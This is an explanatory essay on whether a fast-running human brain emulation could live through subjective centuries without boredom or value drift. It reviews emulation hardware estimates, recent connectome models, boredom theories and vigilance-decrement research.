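# Boredom, adaptation and the stability of values over very long subjective lifetimes

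## Running a human mind fast enough to live for centuries

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If someone did, the emulated person might live through several centuries while people outside the computer aged a few years, because computers can run faster than neurons.

Would such a person still find anything worth doing after 300 years, and would they still care about the same things? Psychologists have studied boredom, the fading of pleasure and the way values shift with age. Philosophers have argued for half a century over whether an endless life must turn tedious. Nobody has lived for 300 years, so any answer has to rely on argument and on evidence from shorter lives. The question also matters in practice because some people hope to use emulations as a supply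 of trusted human thinking while advanced AI arrives. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines that hope.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the right outputs by any means, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

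People change because experience alters their brains, so there is no reason to expect a model that copies only how a person behaves now to change over a century as that person would have.

### Subjective time

The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and few neurons fire more than a few hundred times per second. Electronic signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and transistors switch billions of times per second. An emulation's model neurons pass through the same sequence of states whether the computer takes a second or a millisecond to run it, so the emulated person could not tell the difference without looking at an outside clock.

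The speedup factor is the number of years an emulation experiences for each year that passes outside. Subjective time is time as measured by how much thinking and experience a mind goes through. The two are related by simple multiplication:

subjective time = speedup factor × outside time

| Speedup factor | A subjective century takes | An outside hour feels like | Three outside years contain |
|---|---|---|---|
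| 1 | 100 years | 1 hour | 3 years |
| 100 | 1 year | about 4 days | 300 years |
| 1,000 | 36.5 days | about 42 days | 3,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 53 minutes | about 114 years | 3 million years |

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a one-hour wait for an outsider's answer as six weeks. Live conversation would be unworkable, because someone speaking at 150 words a minute would deliver about one word every seven subjective minutes.

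### What limits the speed

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most detailed account of the consequences of fast emulations. Hanson assumes that emulations, or "ems", have become cheap, and uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what would follow. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. He reasons that a brain works in parallel, so running it a thousand times faster should take about a thousand times as much hardware.

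If running a mind a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the hardware, a subjective year costs about the same at any speed, because the hardware is needed for only a thousandth of the time. Three centuries of thought would cost no more to run in three years than in 300, but the sponsor would need a hundred times as many machines at once.

The number of machines needed is very uncertain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a survey by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that a human-scale model would need about 10 exaFLOP/s (10 billion billion arithmetic operations per second) and one to three petabytes of memory. Running it a thousand times faster would then take 10,000 exaFLOP/s. The cluster of 100,000 AI chips that xAI assembled in 2024 had a theoretical peak of a little over 100 exaFLOP/s, so nearly a hundred such clusters would be needed. But a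 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail a faithful copy requires. If the lowest figure is right, a single large supercomputer could already run a person at 1,000 times human speed, but if the highest is right, no foreseeable machine could run one at all.

Processing power is also no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the bottleneck for emulating brains the size of a mammal's. Peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links. Over a decade, those rates compound to about 240-fold for processing power, 10-fold for memory bandwidth and 5-fold for the links. A faster emulation has to move its state around more often, although it needs no more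 room to store it.

Distance then sets a harder limit. Brain models typically update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At a speedup of 1,000, the computer has a ten-millionth of a second for each update, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. Real neurons take around a millisecond to pass on a signal, and distant parts of the model need not exchange data at every step. This gives designers some slack, but a very fast mind still has to run on a compact machine.

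Signal delay limits how far apart fast minds can be and still talk comfortably. Hanson calculates that ems (emulated human minds) running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light covers 15 kilometres and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which feels to them like a tenth of a second, about the fastest human reaction time. For ems running at a million times human speed, the limit is 15 metres. A 1,000-fold em talking to another on the far side of the Earth would experience a wait of more than two minutes for each reply, even with a direct signal at the speed of light.

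### Speed, length of life and surroundings

Describing a mind as "running for centuries on a fast computer" mixes up three things that can vary separately: how fast the mind runs, how long it lives by its own count, and how much its surroundings offer it. An emulation that runs at 1,000 times human speed for five hours lives for only about seven months. An emulation at ordinary human speed could live for 300 years if someone kept its computer running that long. Three hundred copies of one person, each running for a year, would produce 300 years of thought without anybody having lived more than one extra year.

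An emulation's surroundings depend on its designers. In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, emulated minds spend their leisure in very comfortable and beautiful virtual worlds, among colleagues who run at the same speed. An emulation working alone on a research problem through a text terminal would live in conditions closer to solitary confinement.

The evidence about ordinary humans divides along the same lines. Research on boredom and on people who watch screens for rare signals is mainly about surroundings, and it covers minutes to months. Studies of how feelings adapt to lasting circumstances, how values change through adulthood, and whether people grow wiser are about length. So are the philosophical argument about tedium, which is supposed to hold however rich the surroundings are, and Hanson's prediction that ems grow too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries. Research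 on people's sense of remaining time concerns the length they expect, which can differ from the length they get. For example, an emulation might live for 500 years while believing every evening that its operators will delete it in the morning.

No human mind has ever run at a different speed, so there is no evidence about the effects of speed itself. There is little reason to expect a direct effect if the virtual surroundings run equally fast. The harm is indirect, because anything from the outside world arrives less often in subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, a daily newspaper arrives once every 2.7 subjective years. A fast mind that depends on outsiders for news, friendship or instructions therefore gets little stimulation, whatever its designers intended, and the research on monotony applies to it. A mind that lives among equally fast companions avoids most of this problem.

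### Brain emulation in late 2026

Living for centuries this way requires a mind that runs faster than real time, but the largest brain models currently run slower. The closest to a human-scale simulation is a model by Lu and colleagues, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe. It has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons), and it ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. At that rate, three years in the outside world would contain between 9 and 17 subjective days. The model also contained no person to experience those days, because the researchers estimated its wiring from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, far too coarse to capture the connections that make up one person's memories and character.

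The progress so far has been in small animals. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, made with the Janelia research campus in Virginia. Such a map, called a connectome, records which neurons connect to which, and this one covers about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished connectome of an entire male fly's central nervous system. Hobbyists soon used it to "play" video games.

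The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined those demonstrations and writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells on either side, so modellers have to guess or fit these values.

Eon Systems had already said in March that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. A simplified model of about 140,000 neurons receives taste, touch and visual signals from a virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a handful of output neurons (a real fly has over 1,000) and passes it to separate controllers trained to move the legs as a fly does. The model largely lacks learning and hormonal changes.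 Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 survey, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the model is not a full copy of a fly.

In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026), with Bingni Brunton and other colleagues, connected the wiring of a nematode worm, which has some 300 neurons and no legs, to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and the result walked very much like a fly. This showed how little a lifelike performance proves. Similarly, if an emulation of a person talked just like its original on the first day, that would not show that it would change over a century as the original would have.

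GeekWire reported in November 2025 on a model of the whole mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku 32 times slower than real time, which is fast for a model that divides each neuron into hundreds of parts. It has no plasticity, meaning its connections do not change with experience.

Most of this work leaves out long-term plasticity, which is the important omission for the question of long lives. The hardware scenarios in the 2025 survey leave it out too, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that such emulations could not form new memories. A mind of this kind could run for 300 subjective years without accumulating any experience, so researchers could not use it to learn whether a person grows bored or changes their values over that time. Adding long-term plasticity will take extra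 computing power that nobody has yet estimated well.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates that full emulations of a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is probably a few decades away. The human estimate is little more than an informed guess. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and imaging the rest within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. But AI that traces neurons through images has helped cut the cost of mapping each neuron from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent fish projects. Faster progress in AI could shorten the wait considerably.

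### Measuring values, and where the human record stops

Until a human mind can be run fast enough to live for centuries, the evidence has to come from people with ordinary brains and lifespans. Psychologists use the word "values" for the broad goals that a person treats as important across situations, such as security, achievement or care for others. They measure values mostly by questionnaire. In panel studies, they ask the same people the same questions again years later and report two quite different kinds of result.

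Mean-level change is a shift in a group's average score. Rank-order stability is how well people keep their positions relative to one another, which researchers measure by correlating people's scores from two testings. If everyone in a group comes to care more about security by the same amount, the mean rises but the rank order stays the same. If half the group comes to care much more and the other half much less, the rank order can change greatly even though the mean may not change at all.

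Predicting how one emulated person will change requires both mean-level change and rank-order stability. Mean-level change shows the direction in which people tend to move, and rank-order stability shows how much individuals vary around that tendency. If the standard deviation of scores in the group stays the same and the correlation between earlier and later scores is r, the standard deviation of individual changes is √(2(1 − r)) times that of the scores. Even a correlation of 0.7 gives a ratio of about 0.77. Some of this variation is error in the questionnaire, but some reflects real differences in how people change, so a person can change even when the group average does not.

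The best panel studies of this kind span two to three decades. We can't tell from a 30-year trend whether it would level off, continue or reverse over the remaining 270 years of a 300-year life. Very old people extend the record a little, but their brains have aged as well as gathered experience, and an emulation need not age. Jeanne Calment, the longest-lived person on record, died in 1997 at the age of 122. An emulation of a forty-year-old, running at 1,000 times human speed, would pass that subjective age in about thirty days.

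## How boredom works

Boredom is the first problem many people think of when they imagine living for centuries. Psychologists have mostly studied it by giving volunteers a dull task for a few minutes. These experiments have led to fairly exact theories of what makes a person bored, with implications for long lives.

Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues (2012), in *The Unengaged Mind*, define boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". A person must want to do something to be bored, so someone lying on a beach with no wish to do anything is not bored, and neither is someone too apathetic to want anything.

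### Attention and meaning

Eastwood and colleagues explain boredom as a failure of attention. Bored people can't focus on the thoughts or surroundings that a satisfying activity requires. They notice this failure and blame their surroundings for it. By this definition, someone who keeps rereading the same paragraph is bored if they blame the book for being dull, but not if they blame their own tiredness.

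People can also be bored while concentrating well, for example while copying out a list of references. *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (Westgate and Wilson, 2018) therefore adds lack of meaning as a second cause of boredom. According to its "meaning and attentional components" (MAC) model, people have trouble paying attention when a task demands much more or much less than their mental resources, and they find a task meaningless when it serves no goal they currently value. Either problem is enough to cause boredom. Across 14 studies with 1,364 participants, trouble concentrating and lack of meaning each independently predicted boredom. People also found a dull task less boring when the researchers offered a donation to charity for doing it.

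The two causes have different remedies. Designers of a virtual world could keep its puzzles at the right difficulty indefinitely, but they could not make the puzzles matter to someone who had stopped caring about puzzles. If people's values weaken or change over a long life, they may become bored by activities that used to absorb them, even though the activities have not changed.

### Boredom as a signal to switch

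People often tire of activities that once interested them. To explain this, *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Time spent on one activity can't be spent on another, and economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost. The paper proposes that boredom is how this cost feels when the alternative is exploring, meaning trying something whose payoff is uncertain.

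In their model, the value of an activity has two parts:

total value = Q + VOI

Q is the reward a person expects from the activity, given what they already know. VOI, the value of information, is how much better off they will be later because of what the activity teaches them now. Boredom depends on a comparison:

boredom with an activity = total value of the best alternative − total value of the activity

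If the result is negative, the person has no reason to stop. The value of information is itself a product:

VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is how much a person's choices would improve, on average, after seeing the result. Need is the number of times they could use that improvement in the future, with later times counting for less.

As someone masters a task, its results stop surprising them, so Gain falls towards zero. The task may be as pleasant and well paid as ever, but its total value drops to Q alone. A task that is far too hard or purely random offers no Gain from the start, because the person learns nothing from it.

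Meanwhile, the alternatives become more attractive because the person has not checked them lately. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two levers. One always gives a reward of 1. The other starts at 0, and its reward moves up or down by 1 each round with equal probability. Its average reward is always 0, so it is always worse on average. But after four unobserved rounds, there is a 5 in 16 chance that its reward has risen above 1, and after 100 rounds the chance is 46%. Its average advantage over the safe lever, counting the cases where it is worse as zero, grows from 0.44 per round after four rounds to about 3.5 after 100. Pulling it once loses 1 on average but shows whether to switch for the following rounds, so an agent that has pulled the safe lever for long enough should try the other one.

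Exploration is more worthwhile for people who expect a long future, because they will have more chances to use what they find. In experiments where people choose between trying something new and sticking with a familiar option, they explore more when they know that more rounds remain. On this account, someone expecting to live for centuries should lose patience with a mastered task sooner than someone with a year left, and get more out of learning something new.

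A related model gives a formula for how hard to work at learning. Njaradi, Latham and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, calculate the best learning speed for an agent that pays a cost for learning quickly:

best learning speed = √((final performance − current performance) / cost of effort)

When the remaining improvement shrinks to a quarter of its original size, the agent should learn half as fast, and at mastery it should stop learning. This result was derived for artificial neural networks with no feelings to report, so it supports the idea that losing interest is logical but gives no evidence about how it feels.

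The best evidence on how people experience boredom comes from three experiments by Geana and colleagues (2016), which Agrawal and colleagues describe. In the first, people predicted a series of numbers between 0 and 100. One group got numbers that clustered around an average they could learn, another got completely random numbers, and a third saw each answer before predicting it. The less people learned from the task, the more boredom they reported. In the second experiment, people could switch freely between the three versions. They spent the most time on the learnable one, even though the version that showed the answers paid more.

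In the third experiment, people chose between two levers, knowing they would do another task afterwards. Expecting a more interesting task made them find the levers more boring, even though they couldn't switch to it early.

### When interest comes back

If boredom comes from running out of things to learn, interest should return when there is something to learn again. Agrawal and colleagues model this for a world that changes while nobody is looking:

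VOI = U₀(1 − e^(−kN))

The value of looking again is zero immediately after a visit and rises back towards a maximum, U₀, as the time since that visit, N, increases. The rate of this rise depends on k, which reflects how quickly the world changes. Forgetting should have a similar effect, because a person can relearn what they have forgotten.

Suppose chess gives someone 2 units of ordinary enjoyment and, at first, another 8 from learning (the numbers are invented). The learning value halves with each year of study. Going for walks is always worth 4. Switching is a nuisance, so the person changes activity only when the other one is better by at least 1. While they are away from chess, its learning value recovers from 1 towards 8, reaching 8 − 7e^(−0.05N) after N years.

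| Time | Learning value of chess | Total value of chess | Value of walks minus value of chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 10 | −6 |
| After 1 year of study | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| After 2 years | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After 3 years (stops playing) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After 3 years away | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| After 7 years away (returns) | 3.1 | 5.1 | −1.1 |

The second spell of chess lasts about 19 months, because the person has less to relearn than they first had to learn. The pattern then repeats roughly every eight and a half years, so the person would return to chess about 34 times over 300 years.

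New content raises an activity's value faster than forgetting does. If somebody invents a variant of chess that adds 5 units of learning value in year three, the total rises from 3 to 8 and the person keeps playing. But if the person forgets nothing and chess never changes, k is zero, the value of chess stays at 3, and they never return.

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would be close to that last case if it relied on players in the outside world for new ideas, because seven years of their play would take 7,000 subjective years.

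Bored people can also supply the new content themselves. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, treats tedium as a sign that mental effort is producing less and less progress and that a better method is worth looking for. Her example is John Napier, who complained in 1614 about the tedium of long multiplications and divisions while presenting logarithms, which replace them with addition and subtraction. Napier was also advertising his invention, so the complaint is weak evidence of what led him to it. Still, logarithms gave people tired of arithmetic a good deal of new mathematics to explore.

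In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) built a similar process into artificial agents. An agent that only seeks out interesting results can get stuck on a few of them because they never lose their novelty. Yu and colleagues made known results lose value and rewarded the agent for its progress in learning them. These "bored" agents built better models of their surroundings than the other curious agents in the comparison.

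### Fifteen minutes alone in a room

The best-known boredom experiment seems to show that people strongly dislike being alone with their thoughts. *The challenges of the disengaged mind* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports 11 studies. In most of them, college students put away their phones and sat alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, with nothing to do but entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six studies, about half rated their enjoyment at or below the midpoint of a nine-point scale. In another study, 30 people took part at home. Those assigned to read, listen to music or browse the web rated their enjoyment at 6.87 on average, compared with 3.20 for those who just thought.

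In the tenth study, people first felt an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the same shock. Among the 42 who had said they would pay, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once. One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that people shocked themselves because they found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant.

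Fox and colleagues replied in *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014) that 57% of participants never pressed the shock button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. A shock lasts a second or two, so nearly everyone spent nearly all of the 15 minutes thinking. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues answered in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, and that giving people time to prepare topics had not helped.

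Later experiments give a better explanation of the shocks. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested 254 people in four studies and concluded that many were curious about what the shocks would feel like. In the first study, 70 people could press four buttons, which gave a mild, familiar, strong or unpredictable shock. Sixty-two of them shocked themselves, and most tried every kind, although someone who only wanted a distraction from thinking could have kept to the mild shock. The participants also rated the waiting period as slightly pleasant, and in other studies helping people to think pleasant thoughts did not stop them from pressing. Participants who were more bored did press more often, which fits the idea that boredom pushes people towards anything that might teach them something.

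Monotonous stimulation can have a stronger effect than an empty room. Havermans and colleagues (2015) showed people the same 85-second clip of indoor tennis over and over for an hour. More than 90% gave themselves electric shocks, 22 on average. In both situations, the researchers had removed nearly everything people normally do when bored, so the results show how badly people cope without alternatives, but very little about how they cope with plenty of time.

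### How often adults are bored

In ordinary life, boredom is common but takes up little time. Chin and colleagues (2017), in *Bored in the USA*, asked 3,867 American adults to report their feelings and activities every half hour while awake. Over ten days, 63% reported being bored at least once, but participants overall reported boredom in only 2.8% of the half-hour periods. For someone awake 16 hours a day, that is a little under half an hour a day.

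Younger adults were bored more often than older ones. Boredom also seems to peak in adolescence and diminish with age, according to *Methodological approaches to boredom and its measurement*. This counts against the idea that experience itself makes life duller, because a 60-year-old has had far more of it than a 16-year-old. But in *The association between boredom and mind-wandering weakens with increasing depressive symptom severity*, adult psychiatric patients reported more boredom than patients under 18, although that comparison was exploratory and covered only 94 people. And when Wilson and colleagues repeated their thinking task with people aged 18 to 77, age made no difference to how much they enjoyed it.

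The decline with age is still weak evidence that a 300-year-old would be less bored than a 60-year-old. Adults have more control over their time than teenagers do. Chin and colleagues found that differences in how people spend their time accounted for up to a third of the gap in how often groups, such as the young and the old, were bored. Brain aging may also reduce people's desire for stimulation, which would not happen in an emulation that doesn't age.

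Birth year may also explain part of the difference. The New Statesman (2024) reported that the share of American students who agreed that they were often bored rose by more than 1% a year between 2010 and 2017. Tam and Inzlicht's *Fast-forward to boredom* (2024) also cites a meta-analysis that found rising boredom across birth cohorts, and dates the overall increase among young people to the period between 2008 and 2020. If each generation is more easily bored than the last, a survey taken in a single year will overstate how much boredom declines with age.

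The evidence that boredom has risen is fairly limited. In March 2026, Katy Tam was still citing two studies, one American and one Chinese (Macdonald, 2026, *Katy Tam's Life Hacks Research Lab offers simple advice*). Most of the research covers adolescents and young adults, according to PsyPost, so it may not apply to older people.

In *People are increasingly bored in our digital age* (2024), Tam and Inzlicht suggest that digital media are partly responsible for the rise in boredom, because they divide people's attention and raise the level of engagement they expect. If so, giving an emulation an endless supply of short videos could make everything else seem duller to it. That would fit the opportunity-cost model, in which an attractive alternative makes the current activity more boring.

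### Passing boredom and boredom proneness

Boredom can be a passing state, but psychologists also measure boredom proneness, a lasting tendency to get bored often and in many settings. Farmer and Sundberg, who published the standard questionnaire in 1986, found that people with high scores tended to be more depressed, hopeless and lonely. The direction of cause is unclear, since depression can make activities seem pointless, and years of boredom could make a person depressed. Boredom is still distinct from depression, apathy and anhedonia (the inability to feel pleasure), according to research cited in *It's like your days are empty and yet there's life all around*, a study of boredom and homelessness.

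A person who lives for 300 years will sometimes be bored, but their life would become tedious only if the boredom eventually stopped going away. That could happen if boredom proneness rises with the number of years lived, or if the person runs out of activities that relieve temporary boredom. Fifteen-minute experiments can't establish either. The relevant evidence would be a rise in boredom proneness among people who have long had interesting things to do. Surveys of ordinary adults suggest that, if anything, boredom proneness falls with age.

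Brain damage can make someone more prone to boredom. *Methodological approaches to boredom and its measurement* reports higher boredom scores among people with traumatic brain injuries. An inaccurate brain emulation might have a similar problem from its first day. If it then spent a century bored, its operators could easily blame its boredom on the length of its life, when the cause was a fault in the copying.

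### What a longer life would change

The opportunity-cost formulas don't include the number of years lived. A 300-year-old who takes up the cello has almost as much to learn as a 30-year-old beginner and, according to the model, should find it almost as interesting.

Over a very long life, new fields may offer less novelty because they overlap with what a person already knows. Someone who plays the violin has less to learn from the cello, and a tenth language contains fewer surprises than a second. If each new field takes ten years to exhaust, a person needs 30 of them for 300 years and 300 for 3,000, and the later ones will overlap more with the earlier ones. Nobody has measured how quickly this overlap grows. Forgetting, new inventions and other people's work all give a person more to learn, and a large society of emulations might produce new things faster than any one member could learn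 them.

Agrawal and colleagues' opportunity-cost model and Westgate and Wilson's MAC model make different predictions about someone who has exhausted every activity. In the opportunity-cost model, boredom is the gap between the current activity and the best alternative. If every activity has become equally stale, the gap is zero and the model predicts no boredom, although the person's life has become worse. In the MAC model, the same person would be bored if nothing they did served a goal they valued, or merely apathetic if they also no longer wanted anything to do. Philosophers who argue that endless life must be tedious usually have this kind of person in mind, and no experiment has come close to producing one.

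Confinement to one job is a much more likely cause of boredom. An emulation whose operators keep it on a single mastered task has nothing left to learn from the task and no way to leave it. Geana and colleagues' third experiment suggests that it would be even more bored if it knew about more interesting work it was not allowed to do. Boredom could set in within weeks of subjective time.

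## Attention and motivation in long, monotonous work

An emulation kept on one task it had mastered would probably get bored, but its operators would also want to know whether its performance would decline. Psychologists have studied whether people get worse at long, monotonous work since the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. The observers were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer their watches lasted. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

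### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth published his "clock test" in 1948. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a pointer that moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once per hundred steps, and the volunteers had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between.

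People on a monotonous watch detect fewer rare signals as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review chapter, reports that detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly until the end. People who took a half-hour break recovered completely.

The decline slows over time. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, like Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. On very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

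### Failing to see a signal and failing to report it

A radar operator who misses a submarine may have been unable to tell it from the background. Alternatively, the operator may have seen something doubtful and decided not to report it. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits. It gives two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

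Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the watcher can tell signals from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the watcher requires before reporting a signal. The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose a watcher starts by catching 84% of signals and later catches only 69% (the numbers are invented). The false alarms show what has changed:

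| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 84% | 7% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Later, if only the criterion gets stricter | 69% | 2% | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Later, if only sensitivity falls | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

An employer who counted only detections couldn't tell the two later cases apart. Rewarding reports of doubtful signals might improve the stricter watcher's performance, but the less sensitive watcher would just raise more false alarms.

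Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether the vigilance decrement occurs because watchers become stricter about reporting a signal or less sensitive to it. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the dispute in *The vigilance decrement*. By the late 1970s, most studies showed watchers becoming stricter, and sensitivity seemed to fall only in tasks where events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. But a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 conditions from 42 studies, found that sensitivity fell in the large majority of conditions, by an average of 0.71 standardized units.

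The formula for d′ may produce some of that loss. Suppose someone starts with 90% hits and 1% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 3.6. If their criterion rises by 0.5 and nothing else changes, their hit rate drops to 78% and their underlying false-alarm rate to about 0.2%. In a block with 75 non-signals, they will probably make no false alarms. The formula gives no finite value for a rate of zero, so researchers replace the zero with a small number such as 1%. The calculated d′ is then 3.1, although the person can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

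Thomson and colleagues tested for this problem by asking people to spot the names of four-legged creatures in a series of words. For one group, they added names of creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to the real targets and these lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and only the stricter criterion remained. But McCarley and Yamani varied the signals' strength and found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses, in which people miss even obvious signals. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that it would be wrong to dismiss all of them.

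A stricter criterion may partly result from learning. Volunteers usually practise with frequent signals, so they begin the real watch expecting too many and report fewer as they discover how rare the signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies supports this explanation. Learning can't fully explain the change, though, because a half-hour break restored performance in Mackworth's test, and people presumably didn't forget the signal rate while they rested.

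### Why attention slips

According to the resource-depletion theory, attention draws on a limited store that effort uses up and rest refills. Thomson and colleagues (2015) proposed a resource-control theory instead, in which the total capacity for attention stays the same and people's minds wander by default. In this theory, keeping a goal in mind takes executive control, which weakens during a long task, so more of the capacity goes to unrelated thoughts. Kurzban and colleagues (2013) explain the decline in attention by opportunity cost, much as the model in the previous section explains boredom. They propose that people withdraw their attention when the task offers too little in return.

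These theories differ on whether anything besides rest can stop the decline. If people run out of a resource, encouragement might improve their performance throughout, but they should still get worse at the usual rate. If they are diverting attention elsewhere, they could keep it on the task given a good enough reason.

In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested this by telling some students how well they were doing. The students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key when they saw a zero, ignoring the letter D and its mirror image. Everyone got a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, and one group also saw its accuracy during the pause.

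Among 595 students who did the task for nine minutes, sensitivity hardly changed with feedback but fell without it by 0.60 standard deviations of the change across individuals. Part of the benefit came from an early improvement in the feedback group. From the second block to the last, sensitivity fell in both groups, by 0.27 with feedback and 0.50 without. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, it fell overall by 0.40 with feedback and 1.09 without.

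Feedback made no difference in a third experiment, with 281 students at the University of Notre Dame. These students scored much higher on reasoning tests than those in the first experiment, and a combined analysis suggested that feedback mainly helps people with lower scores. Robison and colleagues thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, and the change of university may have mattered in other ways.

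Still, the two successful experiments are hard to explain with the simplest form of depletion theory, because both groups had the same amount of rest. A defender could reply that feedback makes people use more of a shrinking store, which hides the decline for a while. Testing that would require much longer sessions.

*Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 68 research reports with more than 10,000 participants, found that people's minds wander more as a task goes on. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) interrupted 310 students during a ten-minute task to ask where their attention was. On a scale from 1 (completely on-task) to 5 (completely off-task), the average rose from 1.44 to 1.82, while an index of accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.77. Students whose mind-wandering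 increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the correlation between the two changes was −0.48). This doesn't establish that mind-wandering causes mistakes, because people who notice that they are doing badly may also give up and think about something else.

The resource-control theory predicts more specifically that executive control should weaken along with vigilance. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested this with data from 617 people who did a 33-minute task. They measured control by how much arrows pointing the wrong way slowed people down. Control weakened, but its decline had a correlation of only −0.14 with the fall in detections, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. People whose control held steady still missed more signals over time. The measure of change in control was unreliable,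 so the true link could be stronger, but these results give little reason to think that weakening control is the main cause of the fall in detections.

The cause of declining attention matters more for an emulation than for an ordinary worker. If attention depends on a physical store that runs down, engineers might be able to refill it in software. If people withdraw attention because the task isn't worth it to them, the operators would have to change the task, the rewards or the person's motives, and changing someone's motives is a much more serious intervention.

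### What restores performance

Rest works best in these experiments. Mackworth's half-hour break brought full recovery. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which a 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

Interruptions can improve attention even without rest. Mackworth asked some volunteers to wait for a telephone call while they watched the clock. When the call came after an hour, they were told to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. Shalev attributes this to the motivating message, whereas Klein and Feltmate credit the interruption, because urging people to be attentive had no effect. Mackworth's result is consistent with both explanations, since the call interrupted the task and also delivered the message.

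Money also helps people sustain attention. Luna and colleagues cite a study by Reteig and colleagues in which an unexpected reward after an hour of work reversed part of the decline. In another, by Esterman and colleagues, people sustained attention better when an error could cost them a large sum. Even false feedback improved performance in several studies, so people may benefit from believing that someone is tracking how well they do.

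Making a monotonous task more complex does not reliably prevent performance from declining. In some experiments, people monitored up to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. In another, watching three displays at once made the decline worse. Training is more promising. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials until they could do a detection task almost automatically, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the session.

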